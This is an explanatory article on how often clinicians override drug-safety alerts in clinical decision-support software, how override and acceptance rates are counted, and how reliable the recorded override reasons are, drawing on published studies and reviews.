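# Clinician Override Rates and Alert Fatigue in Clinical Decision Support

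## What a decision-support alert is and what counts as an override

Clinical decision support is software that advises clinicians as they work, most visibly by warning them about the drugs they prescribe. It is usually part of a computerized order entry system, the program doctors use to order drugs and tests. A decision-support alert is a message that appears on the clinician's screen when one of the software's rules matches the patient's record or the new order. Clinicians usually go ahead with the order unchanged, which researchers call an override. Researchers have disagreed for more than twenty years about what the large number of overrides means.

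### One prescription, from order to signature

A patient who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, comes to a clinic with a painful knee, and the doctor selects ibuprofen on the order screen. Ibuprofen is a non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug (NSAID), a class that raises the risk of serious bleeding in people on warfarin. HL7, the organization that sets technical standards for exchanging health data, uses this pair as a worked example in its guide to building interaction alerts, *Potential Drug-Drug Interaction (PDDI) CDS IG*.

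In the guide's design, the patient-record system sends a request to a separate checking service. The request identifies the user, the context and the server that holds the patient's data. The check can run when the doctor selects a drug and again when the doctor is ready to sign, which HL7's *Order Sign* defines as a separate trigger. Running it both times could show the same warning twice, so the guide includes a way to link the two checks. Other systems run the check inside the order entry program. Either way, the software pairs the new drug with each drug on the patient's list and looks up each pair in a database of known interactions.

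Hospitals seldom compile that database themselves. Many American hospitals buy it from a company such as First DataBank or Medi-Span. In the Netherlands, a single national database supplies every pharmacy and prescribing system, according to *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, 2009). Van der Sijs led the introduction of electronic prescribing at Erasmus University Medical Center in Rotterdam, and began her research after physicians there admitted that they often confirmed orders without reading the alerts.

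Whether an alert appears also depends on the patient's medication list. In the United States, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) sets the criteria for federal certification of health software. ONC's *§170.315(a)(4) Drug-drug, drug-allergy interaction checks for CPOE* requires checks only on structured data, meaning entries in coded fields. If warfarin is mentioned only in a scanned letter from another hospital, the software need not show an alert. Conversely, an alert can appear because of warfarin the patient no longer takes if nobody has updated the list.

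Suppose the list is right. The window shows the two drugs and the danger, and the doctor can cancel the ibuprofen, change the order to a safer painkiller, or keep it and sign. According to Van der Sijs, the doctor has to read the alert, understand it, weigh the drug's disadvantages against its benefits, and then click the intended option. Errors can occur at each step. If a doctor decides to cancel but clicks the wrong button, the log entry is the same as if the doctor had considered the bleeding risk and accepted it. Cancelling is not always safe either, because a patient can lose a needed drug over a warning that did not apply.

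### Kinds of alert, and how hard they are to get past

The warfarin warning is a drug-drug interaction alert. An allergy alert appears when the new drug, or a related one, matches an entry on the patient's allergy list. Dose alerts compare the amount ordered with a permitted range, and duplicate-drug alerts catch a second order for the same drug or a close equivalent. Kidney-function alerts rely on a laboratory result to warn that an ordinary dose may build up in a patient whose kidneys clear the drug slowly. Age alerts flag drugs unsuitable for children or older people, and similar rules cover pregnancy and breastfeeding.

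Software also shows reminders about preventive care, such as an overdue vaccination. The term "override" fits these reminders awkwardly because the clinician has not placed an order that could be kept despite a warning. Dismissing a reminder may only mean that the visit was about something else.

The usefulness of an alert depends heavily on how much patient data the system uses. A basic interaction check, for example, gives the same warning for a frail patient with a history of bleeding as for a healthy one. In *Physicians' Perceptions on the usefulness of contextual information*, Jung, Riedmann and colleagues (2012) follow an older division between basic decision support, which includes checks for interactions, allergies and duplicates, and advanced support, which also uses the patient's diseases, pregnancy or laboratory tests. They surveyed 223 physicians at hospitals in Amsterdam, Copenhagen,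 Denain and Sofia in 2010 and 2011, and none of the ordering systems there had advanced functions.

Alerts also differ in how they reach the clinician. An interruptive alert must be answered or dismissed before the clinician can go on. A passive alert might be a line of coloured text beside the order, and the clinician can sign without touching it or even noticing it. In Denain, physicians saw warnings only if they clicked a button to check the prescription. "Override" has its clearest meaning for interruptive alerts, because the clinician must act to close the window. With a passive alert, nobody can tell from the log whether the clinician rejected the advice or never saw it.

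ONC's US certification rules let developers decide how to display an interaction warning, but require that authorized users or administrators be able to adjust which severity levels appear. Changing this setting doesn't change the severity ratings themselves. Two hospitals that buy the same database can therefore show their clinicians very different numbers of alerts.

Interruptive alerts are either soft stops or hard stops. A clinician can override a soft stop, in some systems with a single click and in others with a typed reason or a password for the most dangerous combinations. A hard stop blocks the order unless the clinician changes it. Van der Sijs describes a hospital system in which no doctor could override a penicillin allergy alert, and worries that allergy records often rest on incomplete or only partly correct information from patients. Jung and colleagues describe a compromise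 in which the software ranks alerts by priority and reserves hard stops for life-threatening ones. Hospitals have tested hard stops in trials, with mixed consequences for patients. Hard stops are a special case when counting overrides, because compliance is complete by design and doesn't show whether the clinician agreed.

### How the alerts became standard

Hospitals began building such systems well before governments required them. In *What to Do About CPOE Alarm Fatigue*, Payne and Weir (2015) trace the enthusiasm to a 1998 article in *The Journal of the American Medical Association* that reported a 55% fall in serious medication errors. Payne and Weir describe this as a fall in adverse drug events, meaning injuries from medicines, which would be a stronger result because many medication errors injure nobody. The article's findings contributed to a recommendation of computerized ordering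 in *To Err Is Human*, the Institute of Medicine's report on patient safety, and purchasers of health care such as the Leapfrog group then began promoting it too.

A second American study, from 1999, found an 86% reduction in serious errors that nobody had caught in time. Van der Sijs points out that the reduction took four and a half years, during which the hospital kept measuring its errors and adjusting the decision support. A hospital that installs a purchased set of rules and never adjusts them has no particular reason to expect the same reduction.

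The Medicare and Medicaid incentive programs then spread the alerts across American practice by paying clinicians and hospitals to use certified electronic records. The first certification rule, which the federal test procedure *§170.302 (a) Drug-drug, drug-allergy interaction checks* dates to July 28, 2010, required software to generate interaction and allergy warnings in real time. Physicians in the first stage of the program had to attest that they had kept these checks switched on for the whole reporting period. *Drug Interaction Checks* (2014), an instruction sheet from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, allowed no exclusions. The measure was a yes-or-no question that did not cover how many alerts physicians saw or how many were right.

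In October 2026 ONC cut 14 of its 60 certification criteria and revised seven more, according to *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026). The requirement for software to include interaction checks remains, as the rule itself, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), does not list them among the criteria for removal or revision.

### What counts as an override

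A clinician overrides an alert by going ahead with the order unchanged. Van der Sijs uses the term this way, as does *Modulators Influencing Medication Alert Acceptance*, a 2022 review of 60 articles. The review counts an alert as accepted only if the clinician cancels the order or modifies it so that the alert no longer applies. Some responses therefore fit neither definition. If a doctor responds to a warning about warfarin and ibuprofen by halving the ibuprofen dose, the order has changed, but the alert still applies because the two drugs still interact.

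HL7's *StructureDefinition CDSHooksFeedback*, which specifies how a record system reports back on an alert, permits only two outcomes, "accepted" and "overridden", and an acceptance must list at least one suggestion that the clinician took. During the drafting, Vetter (2020) explained in *Using OverrideReason / Feedback outside suggestion* that a clinician overrides an alert as a whole but accepts only particular suggestions inside it. If a doctor reads a warning, closes the window and deletes the ibuprofen order by hand, the alert has had its intended effect, but the system cannot report an acceptance.

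More commonly, the doctor keeps both drugs, brings forward the patient's next blood test and explains which signs of bleeding to watch for. This counts as an override because the order is unchanged, even though the alert may have prompted both precautions. Van der Sijs notes that a "clean" override rate that excluded such responses would be lower than the rate she measured.

The override rate is the number of overrides divided by the number of alerts shown. If a study classifies every alert as either overridden or accepted, the remainder is the acceptance rate. The number of alerts shown is sometimes unknown. The system at Erasmus kept no record of an alert if the physician then cancelled the order, so van der Sijs could see only that overrides amounted to 20% of orders. Physicians could have received alerts on 22% of orders and overridden 90% of them, or received alerts on 44% of orders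 and overridden 45%. To find out which was closer, her team had to observe residents on the internal medicine wards without telling them the purpose.

Many systems also collect an override reason, which the clinician picks from a list or types. Van der Sijs favours asking for one, partly because it may make the physician reconsider and because pharmacists can use the answers to correct the alert rules. However, the answers may not be honest or careful.

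Everything so far comes from a log, but deciding whether the clinician was right takes a judgement about the patient. An alert is warranted if it should have changed what the clinician did, given this patient's circumstances. The positive predictive value is the share of alerts shown that are warranted. Van der Sijs uses a looser category, the "appropriate" alert, which is correct and current for the patient. The ibuprofen alert is appropriate if the patient does take warfarin, but it may not be warranted if the doctor had already planned a short course with close monitoring and had no better painkiller to offer.

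An override is appropriate if reviewers who have read the patient's record judge it clinically correct. Studies also differ in how they apply this term. Van der Sijs prefers to ask whether an override was justified, and she counts it as unjustified if the physician reasoned from a wrong rule, even if the result happened to be harmless. A panel that looks only at the treatment would accept the same override.

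Alert fatigue is the term with the least settled meaning. Van der Sijs defines it as a state of mind that sets in when alerts take up too much of a clinician's time and mental energy, and that can lead the clinician to override relevant alerts without good reason along with irrelevant ones. Her definition revises an earlier one by Peterson, which attributed alert fatigue to "too many alerts". Hers also covers poor alerts, and it includes alerts that physicians read carelessly as well as those they skip. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* quotes a different definition, in which a physician responds less and less to one type of alert after seeing it repeatedly. A researcher could look for this trend in a log, which would not directly record a state of mind. Under both definitions, clinicians pay less attention to alerts because there are too many of them or too many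 are irrelevant.

Van der Sijs also suggests measuring fatigue by signs that include a high override rate, physicians' complaints, and, for important alerts, overrides that an expert panel cannot justify. Evidence of fatigue has to come mainly from signs other than the override rate, because if a high rate counts as proof of fatigue, fatigue cannot independently explain that rate.

*An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports that prescribers at the hospital it examined overrode 92% of 7,098 interaction alerts. The prescribers may have been right to override them because the hazards hardly mattered for those patients, or they may have stopped reading the alerts. The dispute is over which explanation such a high rate supports, and whether anyone can infer either from the rate alone.

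## How often clinicians override alerts

In most published studies, clinicians override more than half of the alerts they see, and in many studies more than nine in ten. Rates differ widely between hospitals, partly because researchers count overrides in different ways.

### The published figures

In the earliest synthesis, *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (2006), van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues found 17 papers, nine of them with figures on overriding, and concluded that clinicians override 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. The 49% is the lowest rate for alerts about definite allergies at a Boston teaching hospital, and the 96% is for interaction alerts of medium severity in Boston primary care. Doctors at a teaching hospital in Birmingham were far below this range, overriding only 27% of the most serious overdose alerts. The reviewers also mention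 a 40% ceiling for override rates, which Bates and colleagues proposed without giving a reason for the number.

Van der Sijs had a pharmacy student observe residents at Erasmus in their room on two wards for five weeks. Six residents entered 515 prescriptions, 34% of which set off an alert. The residents overrode 161 of the 176 alerts (91%), including 96 of the 98 interaction alerts. Ten of the 15 alerts that changed an order were about duplicate drugs.

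Later reviews have concentrated on drug-drug interaction alerts. Villa Zapata, Subbian and colleagues (2022), in *Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found override rates from 55% to 98% across 34 studies published since 2000. Two other teams combined studies into a single average. Felisberto and colleagues (2024), in *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems*, pooled 16 studies and found an average of 90% (95% confidence interval 85% to 95%). O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, reviewed 44 studies and found an average of 79.8% (interval 73.0% to 86.7%).

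### Whether the rate has changed in twenty years

The range of reported override rates has barely changed since 2006, when it was 49% to 96%. Rates in the individual studies in O'Sullivan's review run from 55.4% to 95.7%. The average could still have changed within that range. Villa Zapata and colleagues list an override rate for 29 of their 34 studies, and the average is 78% for those published up to 2009 and 83% for those published from 2015 to 2020. Rates in the later group run from 55% to 98%, so the five-point difference could easily come from which hospitals happened to publish.

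Repeated measurements in one place are better evidence, and they don't show a lasting fall in override rates either. At the Boston hospital, the override rate for definite allergy alerts rose from 49% to 73% over five years. In Washington State, Payne and colleagues found in 2002 that clinicians overrode 88% of interaction alerts. Bryant and colleagues found 95% there in 2014, and included "no evidence of progress" in their paper's title. The 2002 figure is based on only 108 alerts, so the increase may not be real.

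Recent override rates for drug interaction alerts are similar to the early ones. Clinicians at ten US sites overrode 91% of about three million alerts in a 2019 study, close to the rate at the Saudi hospital in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*. The rate isn't necessarily lower for dangerous combinations. In *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, which covers only "very severe" interaction alerts, prescribers at a large teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts from 2019 to 2021.

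The newest large count, reported in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025), covers interruptive alerts of every kind at one American institution in the first half of 2023. Eleven of the institution's roughly 1,500 different interruptive alerts produced nearly half of all overrides. Users overrode those eleven about 95% of the time and the rest 74.9% of the time. A few badly performing alerts can therefore account for much of an institution's overall override rate.

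### Differences between alert types, settings and countries

Clinicians override some kinds of alert more often than others, but the ranking varies from place to place. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam et al., 2020) compiled ranges by alert type from 23 studies. The table sets these beside the Rotterdam observations and the results of *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* (Yoo, Lee et al., 2020), which analysed 102,887 alerts in the emergency department of a Seoul teaching hospital. The Seoul alerts were passive, and physicians overrode 63.8% of them overall.

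| Alert type | Range across studies (Poly and colleagues) | Rotterdam wards (van der Sijs) | Seoul emergency department (Yoo and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 46–95% | – | 52% |
| Drug-drug interaction | 56–96% | 98% | 66% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 89% | 65% |
| Duplicate drug | – | 80% | 64% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | – | – |

Override rates also vary with the doctor's seniority and the urgency of the patient's condition. In Seoul, residents overrode 64% of alerts and senior faculty 56%. Physicians overrode 57% of alerts for the most urgent patients and 69% for the least urgent.

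A narrowly targeted alert can have a much lower override rate. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) describes a warning for patients whose genes make them slow to break down some NSAIDs. Clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 such alerts, or 37%, and the yearly rate stayed between 34% and 40% from 2020 to 2024. Emergency clinicians overrode 4% and rheumatologists 57%. Clinicians overrode 60% of alerts for patients who had taken an NSAID before and 4% for those who had not.

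Clinicians still override many alerts when doing so is laborious. In *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*, Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015) studied a Japanese hospital whose system warned only about combinations that the drugs' package inserts advise against. To override an alert, a physician had to contact a pharmacist, hear the reasons for the warning and obtain a password that changed daily. Physicians still overrode 111 of 170 alerts (65.3%).

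Override rates for drug interaction alerts span nearly the same range in hospitals and outpatient clinics. In the list compiled by Villa Zapata and colleagues, they run from 64% to 98% for inpatients and from 55% to 95% for outpatients. Studies that cover several alert types are harder to compare because they don't always include the same types. Nanji and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 53% of 157,483 outpatient alerts, according to HealthExec's *Study: Providers override half of CDS alerts*. In a later study of a 793-bed hospital, Nanji's team found a rate of 73.3%, as Becker's Hospital Review reported. The hospital figure covers allergy, interaction and duplicate alerts. The outpatient figure also includes alerts that suggest a substitute from the list of preferred drugs, and clinicians overrode 85% of those.

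Comparisons between countries are weaker still. The countries differ in their software, drug databases and kinds of clinic, so the figures can't show that doctors in one country heed warnings more than doctors in another. Fourteen of the 34 studies in Villa Zapata's review come entirely from Massachusetts, where rates run from 55% to 96%, nearly as wide a range as in the whole review. Four Korean studies reported rates between 68% and 80%, a French hospital reported 69%, and hospitals or clinics in Taiwan and Israel reported 92% and 95%. The lowest rate outside the United States, 57%, comes from Swiss community pharmacies, a different setting from a ward or a doctor's practice. *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts* (Bell, Garfield and colleagues, 2018) found that prescribers observed on three cardiology wards in England overrode 69% of 199 alerts.

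### How counting rules change the rate

An override rate depends first on which alerts a study includes. The review by van der Sijs and colleagues lists a Montreal study in which doctors overrode only 35% of interaction alerts. The software filed some interaction warnings under a separate heading, "toxicity", and doctors overrode 84% of the alerts there. This sorting probably explains the low figure for interactions. At the teaching hospital with the very severe alerts, one combination of two kinds of blood thinner accounted for 49.8% of the total. Switching off that rule would have roughly halved the number of alerts and quite possibly changed the override rate, even if doctors had behaved the same way.

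The choice of database matters for the same reason. *Effect of knowledgebase transition of a clinical decision support system* (Jung, Yu and colleagues, 2023) compared the periods before and after the Seoul hospital replaced its commercial database in 2019. The override rate in the emergency department rose from 60.8% to 67.4%, but the rate for ketorolac, a painkiller, fell from 82.2% to 52.4%. The old database had flagged 62% of ketorolac orders, mostly because of the dose, while the new one flagged 8%, mostly because of drugs that patients should not take with ketorolac.

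Researchers must also decide what counts as accepting an alert. At the American institution with the 1,500 interruptive alerts, merely acknowledging an alert did not count as overriding it. In Seoul, Yoo and colleagues counted a dose alert as overridden only if the physician changed neither the dose nor the length of treatment, so a physician who slightly reduced an excessive dose could count as having accepted the alert.

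Another method checks later records to see whether the problem remains, regardless of the doctor's immediate response. *Event Analysis for Automated Estimation of Absent and Persistent Medication Alerts* (2024) applied it to 11,428 passive alerts. The cause of the alert was gone in 56.1% of all cases and in 80.9% of interaction alerts. If each of these counted as an acceptance, the override rate for interaction alerts would be only 19%, far below the usual figure. But doctors also stop drugs for other reasons, such as the end of a course of treatment, so this method can credit alerts with changes that would have happened anyway.

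Published override rates can differ even for the same set of alerts. A review by Villa Zapata and colleagues lists two studies of outpatient practices in Massachusetts, each covering 36 months, two sites and exactly 24,849 interaction alerts. These are almost certainly the same alerts, but one entry gives 14,966 overrides (60%) and the other 13,766 (55%), the lowest rate in the review. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* also covers 24,849 alerts, from primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard hospitals, and its acceptance rate of 40% agrees with the higher count. The practices had screened out many unimportant warnings beforehand, which may help explain why both rates are low by American standards.

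Clinicians may cancel an order after an alert and later place it again. One of the two interaction alerts that Rotterdam residents heeded was for an antibiotic that could disturb the heart rhythm when combined with another drug. The resident cancelled the order, checked the patient's electrocardiogram and then reordered the antibiotic. A log that stops at the cancellation would record this as an accepted alert.

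In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, Park, Chae and colleagues (2022) looked for such cases in the Seoul emergency department. They counted an override if the same patient received an identical prescription within 48 hours of the alert. According to the log, physicians overrode 200 of the 382 alerts in the sample. After reading the patients' records, the reviewers counted 355 overrides, or 92.9%. At least 155 of the 182 alerts that physicians appeared to have accepted had therefore been overridden.

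An earlier study of the same department, using logs alone, found a rate of 61.9%. The re-order rule explains only part of the gap, because Park and colleagues deliberately chose 20 alerts that physicians often overrode, and the hospital had changed its database between the two studies. They also picked roughly equal numbers of overridden and apparently accepted alerts, so 92.9% is not an estimate for the whole department. Their study does show that a cancellation in the log may not reliably indicate what the patient received.

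Repeated alerts can also raise the override rate, even if they do not affect the doctor's attention. Suppose ten distinct hazards arise during a patient's stay. For four of them, the doctor changes the order at the first alert. The other six each set off five alerts, because the software repeats its warning whenever someone renews the order, and the doctor overrides every one. The doctor has then overridden 30 of 34 alerts, so the override rate is 88% per alert, but only 60% per hazard.

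Both figures describe the same decisions. With ten alerts for each of the six hazards, the rate per alert would rise to 94%, while the rate per hazard would stay at 60%. Under a 48-hour rule, the rate per hazard would be 70% if the doctor re-ordered one of the four cancelled drugs the next day. Few studies report a rate per hazard, though Jung, Yu and colleagues came closer by grouping repeated alerts about the same drug.

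### Why pooled averages need caution

A pooled average is most informative when the studies behind it measure roughly the same thing. Meta-analysts check this with I², the share of the variation between studies that chance cannot explain. I² was 100% in the analysis by Felisberto and colleagues, so the hospitals in the 16 studies had different override rates or counted overrides differently. The 90% is an average of these differing results.

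The midpoint also depends on how much weight each study gets. The 29 rates listed by Villa Zapata and colleagues have a simple average of 81%. Dividing the studies' total overrides by their total alerts gives 90%, because the ten-site US study supplied three-quarters of the alerts. Weighting alone can move the average by nine points, about the same as the gap between the two published pooled figures, but it may not explain that gap because the two teams also chose different studies. A meta-analysis that includes both studies of the 24,849 Massachusetts alerts further distorts the average by counting the same clinicians twice.

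Readers often can't check for such problems. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found that many did not adequately report basic features of the underlying studies, such as the setting and the numbers of patients and physicians. Villa Zapata and colleagues note that the studies they reviewed did not name the source of their interaction rules, although drug databases disagree widely about which interactions are serious.

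The confidence interval of 73.0% to 86.7% from O'Sullivan and colleagues shows the uncertainty in the average override rate, and many individual hospitals fall outside it. A hospital with a rate of 90% therefore can't conclude that its clinicians are unusually dismissive. It would first need to compare itself with hospitals that show similar alerts and count overrides the same way.

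## How the reasons for overrides are recorded and how far they can be trusted

An override rate doesn't show why clinicians overrode the alerts, but many systems ask for a reason at the time, and hospitals now hold millions of these answers. Clinicians often answer in a hurry to close the alert and continue with the order, so researchers have had to work out which answers can be trusted.

### Why hospitals ask, and how

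Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019) found little published work on why hospitals collect override reasons, but list four common motives in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*. The first is legal, because if the patient comes to harm or sues, a reason entered at the time is evidence that the prescriber knew of the danger and had grounds for accepting it. The second is that a reason can spare the hospital pharmacist a phone call to check the order. The other two, which van der Sijs also gives, are to make the prescriber reconsider and to find alert rules that need correcting.

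An override reason that suits one purpose may be useless for another. "Aware of interaction" may help a hospital's lawyers, but a pharmacist can't tell from it whether anyone will monitor the patient, and it doesn't show whether the alert rule needs changing. Override reasons also rarely reach outpatient pharmacies, according to Wright and colleagues.

A hospital can require a reason or leave it optional, and can offer a coded list, a box for free text, or both. Coded reasons are easy to count, but they limit clinicians to the answers on the list. Free text allows any answer, but prescribers who have to fill in the box often type a space or random characters to get past it. They also type patients' details and sometimes passwords, which is partly why Wright's team collected only coded reasons.

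### Two million reasons from ten American sites

Wright and colleagues used data from the ten US sites where clinicians overrode 91% of about three million interaction alerts in 2016. Clinicians gave a coded reason for 2,010,806 of the 2,825,785 overrides (71%). Two sites required a reason. At the other eight, the share of overrides with a reason ranged from 8% to 82%.

The ten sites' lists of override reasons had little in common. They ranged from three options to 100, and the researchers counted 177 different reasons in all, which they sorted into 12 categories. The length of the list can't fully explain how often clinicians gave a reason. They gave one for only 12% of overrides at the site with 100 options, but the rates at the two sites with three options were 8% and 82%.

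| Category | Times chosen | Share of recorded reasons | Sites offering it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will monitor or take precautions | 795,990 | 39.6% | 5 |
| Not clinically significant | 411,782 | 20.5% | 9 |
| Benefit outweighs risk | 365,734 | 18.2% | 9 |
| Patient tolerated previously | 117,923 | 5.9% | 5 |
| Dose adjusted | 101,593 | 5.1% | 3 |
| Not related to drug interactions | 84,911 | 4.2% | 7 |
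| Alert is not the recipient's responsibility | 52,886 | 2.6% | 4 |
| Not ordering a medication | 51,570 | 2.6% | 2 |
| Agreement, though alert was overridden | 11,969 | 0.6% | 3 |
| See comments | 8,387 | 0.4% | 3 |
| Order is urgent | 5,220 | 0.3% | 4 |
| Error in data | 2,841 | 0.1% | 2 |

The top three categories make up 78% of the recorded reasons. Wright and colleagues report this as 78% of all overrides, but clinicians gave no coded reason for 29% of overrides, so the three categories cover only about 56% of the total. One site, which required a reason and offered 16 options, supplied two-thirds of the recorded reasons. The shares in the table therefore depend heavily on that site's menu, and the order could easily differ at another ten hospitals.

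A clinician who selects "Will monitor or take precautions" and means it accepts that the interaction is a real risk, so this reason isn't evidence that the alert was wrong. It also doesn't show that monitoring took place, because it records only an intention. Only one site had linked any of these reasons to an order for the precaution itself, and only for a few interactions. At the other sites, the clinician had to close the alert and then remember to order the blood test or heart tracing separately.

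"Not clinically significant" is the category closest to a complaint about the alert, and Wright and colleagues suggest using it to find rules to switch off or narrow. But its 22 reasons include "clinical judgement" and "reason reviewed", which aren't criticisms of the alert, as well as "inaccurate warning" and "this alert is NOT useful". The category's total therefore doesn't show how many clinicians thought the warning was mistaken, or how many of them were right.

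A doctor can give "benefit outweighs risk" as the reason for overriding an accurate alert. For example, a doctor who accepts a real danger of bleeding because there is "no good alternative" would choose it. It is also a safe choice for a doctor who hasn't read the warning, since it could apply to almost any prescription.

Two of the smaller categories show problems with the override count. Some clinicians chose "order this agent, will stop other drug". They agreed with the warning, but some systems did not let them stop the older drug from the alert window, so they had to override the alert before stopping the drug. Others chose "defer to pharmacist" or "defer to primary physician", but the software did not necessarily notify that person, so a prescriber and a pharmacist could each assume the other had dealt with the hazard.

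Of the 177 reasons, 89 had nothing to do with drug interactions. Clinicians responding to an interaction alert could choose "Patient is NOT Pregnant", "Barrett's esophagus" or "Clearance wrong due to wrong ht/length". They picked these unrelated reasons 84,911 times. Many sites used one list for every kind of medication alert, in some cases because their software allowed only one.

A few of those choices may have made sense. "Will cancel the NSAID", for example, would be a reasonable reply to a warning about warfarin and ibuprofen. Most of the others must be wrong, but they are only the wrong answers that stand out. A clinician who clicks at random is just as likely to land on a plausible reason, so 4% is probably well below the true share of careless answers.

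### Blank and meaningless answers

Physicians who are required to give a reason for an override may still give an uninformative one. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) examined 4,231,743 overrides at two hospitals in Riyadh from June 2015 to December 2017. The alerts covered many hazards, but about 80% were duplicate-drug warnings. Physicians had to choose a reason from a menu, but one of the options was "No Overridden Reason Selected", and they chose it for 37.7% of overrides. For another 43.4% they chose "Physician Approved Override", which only repeats that a physician overrode the alert.

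The more specific answers are doubtful too. Physicians chose "Physician Reviewed Drug Interaction" 329,606 times but overrode only 310,096 interaction alerts, so at least 19,510 of those answers must have been given for other kinds of alerts.

A free-text prompt followed the menu. Physicians typed something for 13,461 overrides, about 0.3%, and 68% of these entries were meaningless, such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh". Some of the others were informative. One physician explained that a patient had received all their prescriptions that day because they were struggling with refills due at different times. No menu option covered this practical cause of a duplicate-drug alert.

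An American system that relied on free text alone did little better. Grizzle, Mahmood and colleagues (2007), in *Reasons Provided by Prescribers When Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts*, studied 291,890 overrides at six Veterans Affairs medical centers. Prescribers had to fill in a reason field for any interaction that the agency rated critical, and the system sent the reason to the pharmacist with the order. Prescribers left 53% of these fields blank, possibly because the software accepted a press of the space bar or enter key as a response.

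Grizzle and colleagues also judged whether each reason would help a pharmacist decide if the order was safe. To count as useful, a reason had to show that the prescriber knew of the interaction and had done something to limit the harm. Only 20% of the responses for critical alerts qualified, or about 43% excluding blanks. "Patient has been taking combination" did not count unless the prescriber added that the patient had tolerated it, because otherwise the pharmacist would still have to call and ask.

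The same system could also attach a reason to the wrong alert. If several warnings appeared in one prescribing session and at least one was critical, the software asked for a single comment and logged it against all of them, including any the prescriber never meant to address.

A clinician who leaves the field blank may still have had a reason. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) found 80 overrides for which clinicians had chosen "other" and left the text box empty. The patients' notes contained a possible reason in 70 of these, most often that the patient had received both drugs before. Prescribers at the Veterans Affairs centers may likewise have seen no point in typing what colleagues could read in the patient's record.

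### Whether clinicians do what they promise

Reviewers can check a clinician's promise to monitor a patient against the patient's record, as Slight and colleagues did in their study of Massachusetts primary care practices. They randomly selected eight overrides from each of the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates, 496 in all. The reason given for 44% of these was "Will monitor as recommended." The team excluded the overrides it judged inappropriate, then followed up the other 338.

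When clinicians overrode an alert by promising to monitor the patient, a pharmacist checked whether they had ordered the relevant test within a fixed period after the alert. The limit was three days for methotrexate and three weeks for the clotting test used with warfarin. Clinicians had ordered the test in 43 of 121 cases (35.5%).

Other reasons were more reliable. In 21 of the 35 cases where clinicians said they would adjust the dose, they did so, or monitored the patient if the alert recommended no particular dose. In 63 of the 78 cases where they wrote that the patient had already tolerated the combination, the records supported this. The records counted as support if the patient had been on the newer drug long enough for it to reach a steady level in the body.

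The 35.5% figure is probably too low for clinicians in general, because the sample includes only the heaviest overriders. Some patients may also have been tested at clinics outside the network, where the pharmacist could not see the results. Follow-through varied considerably by role. Across all types of reasons, staff physicians took the expected action in 67 of 143 cases and medical assistants in 33 of 34, though there were only five assistants.

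Wright and colleagues recommend letting clinicians order the monitoring from the alert window, so that nobody has to remember it later. That seems sensible, but the option alone was evidently not enough in the practices that Slight's team studied, where clinicians could already order follow-up tests when they overrode an alert.

A more recent trial had similar results. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,243 alerts shown to doctors in 15 primary care clinics in 2021 and 2022. The alert appeared when a doctor opened the chart of a patient with chronic kidney disease and uncontrolled high blood pressure. It proposed a drug and a blood test, with both orders already ticked. The doctor had to accept the alert, postpone it to the next visit, or override it and give a reason.

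Doctors overrode 742 of the alerts (59.6%). Every reason on the list except "other" was a promise to do something: repeat the blood pressure measurement, order a different dose, discuss the matter with the patient, or review the chart. Doctors chose one of these for 661 overrides (89%). The list had no option for disagreeing with the advice. Doctors expressed disagreement in the 98 comments they typed, such as "white coat syndrome" (blood pressure that rises only in the clinic) or "Does not have CKD" (chronic kidney disease).

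Samal and colleagues take the popularity of the promises as a sign that doctors understood the recommendation and had good clinical reasons to wait. Many probably did, since the alert appeared before the doctor had spoken to the patient. One doctor wrote "Never met him yet. This field is too early". But a doctor who thought the advice was wrong could choose only "other" or a promise, so the coded answers don't show whether doctors who chose a promise were postponing the recommendation or rejecting it.

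Doctors could postpone the alert without giving a reason. They did this 182 times, and in 18 of those cases they postponed it again at a later visit. Samal and colleagues suggest that some doctors may have postponed it to avoid having to justify themselves.

Doctors who accepted the alert did not always follow through either, and signed only 32.5% of the blood test orders they placed from the alert window. Across the whole trial, however, doctors who saw the alerts signed orders in line with the advice more often than doctors who did not (49.9% versus 34.6%). Some doctors apparently closed the window and then followed its advice another way, so "will discuss with patient" may have been a truthful answer for them.

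### What irritated comments can reveal

So few clinicians write free-text comments that the comments are a poor guide to what most clinicians think, but they can be very useful for locating a particular fault. At Partners HealthCare in Boston, a student researcher reviewing overrides noticed by chance that some comments sounded angry. Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Cranky comments*, then tested whether such comments could be used to find broken alerts systematically.

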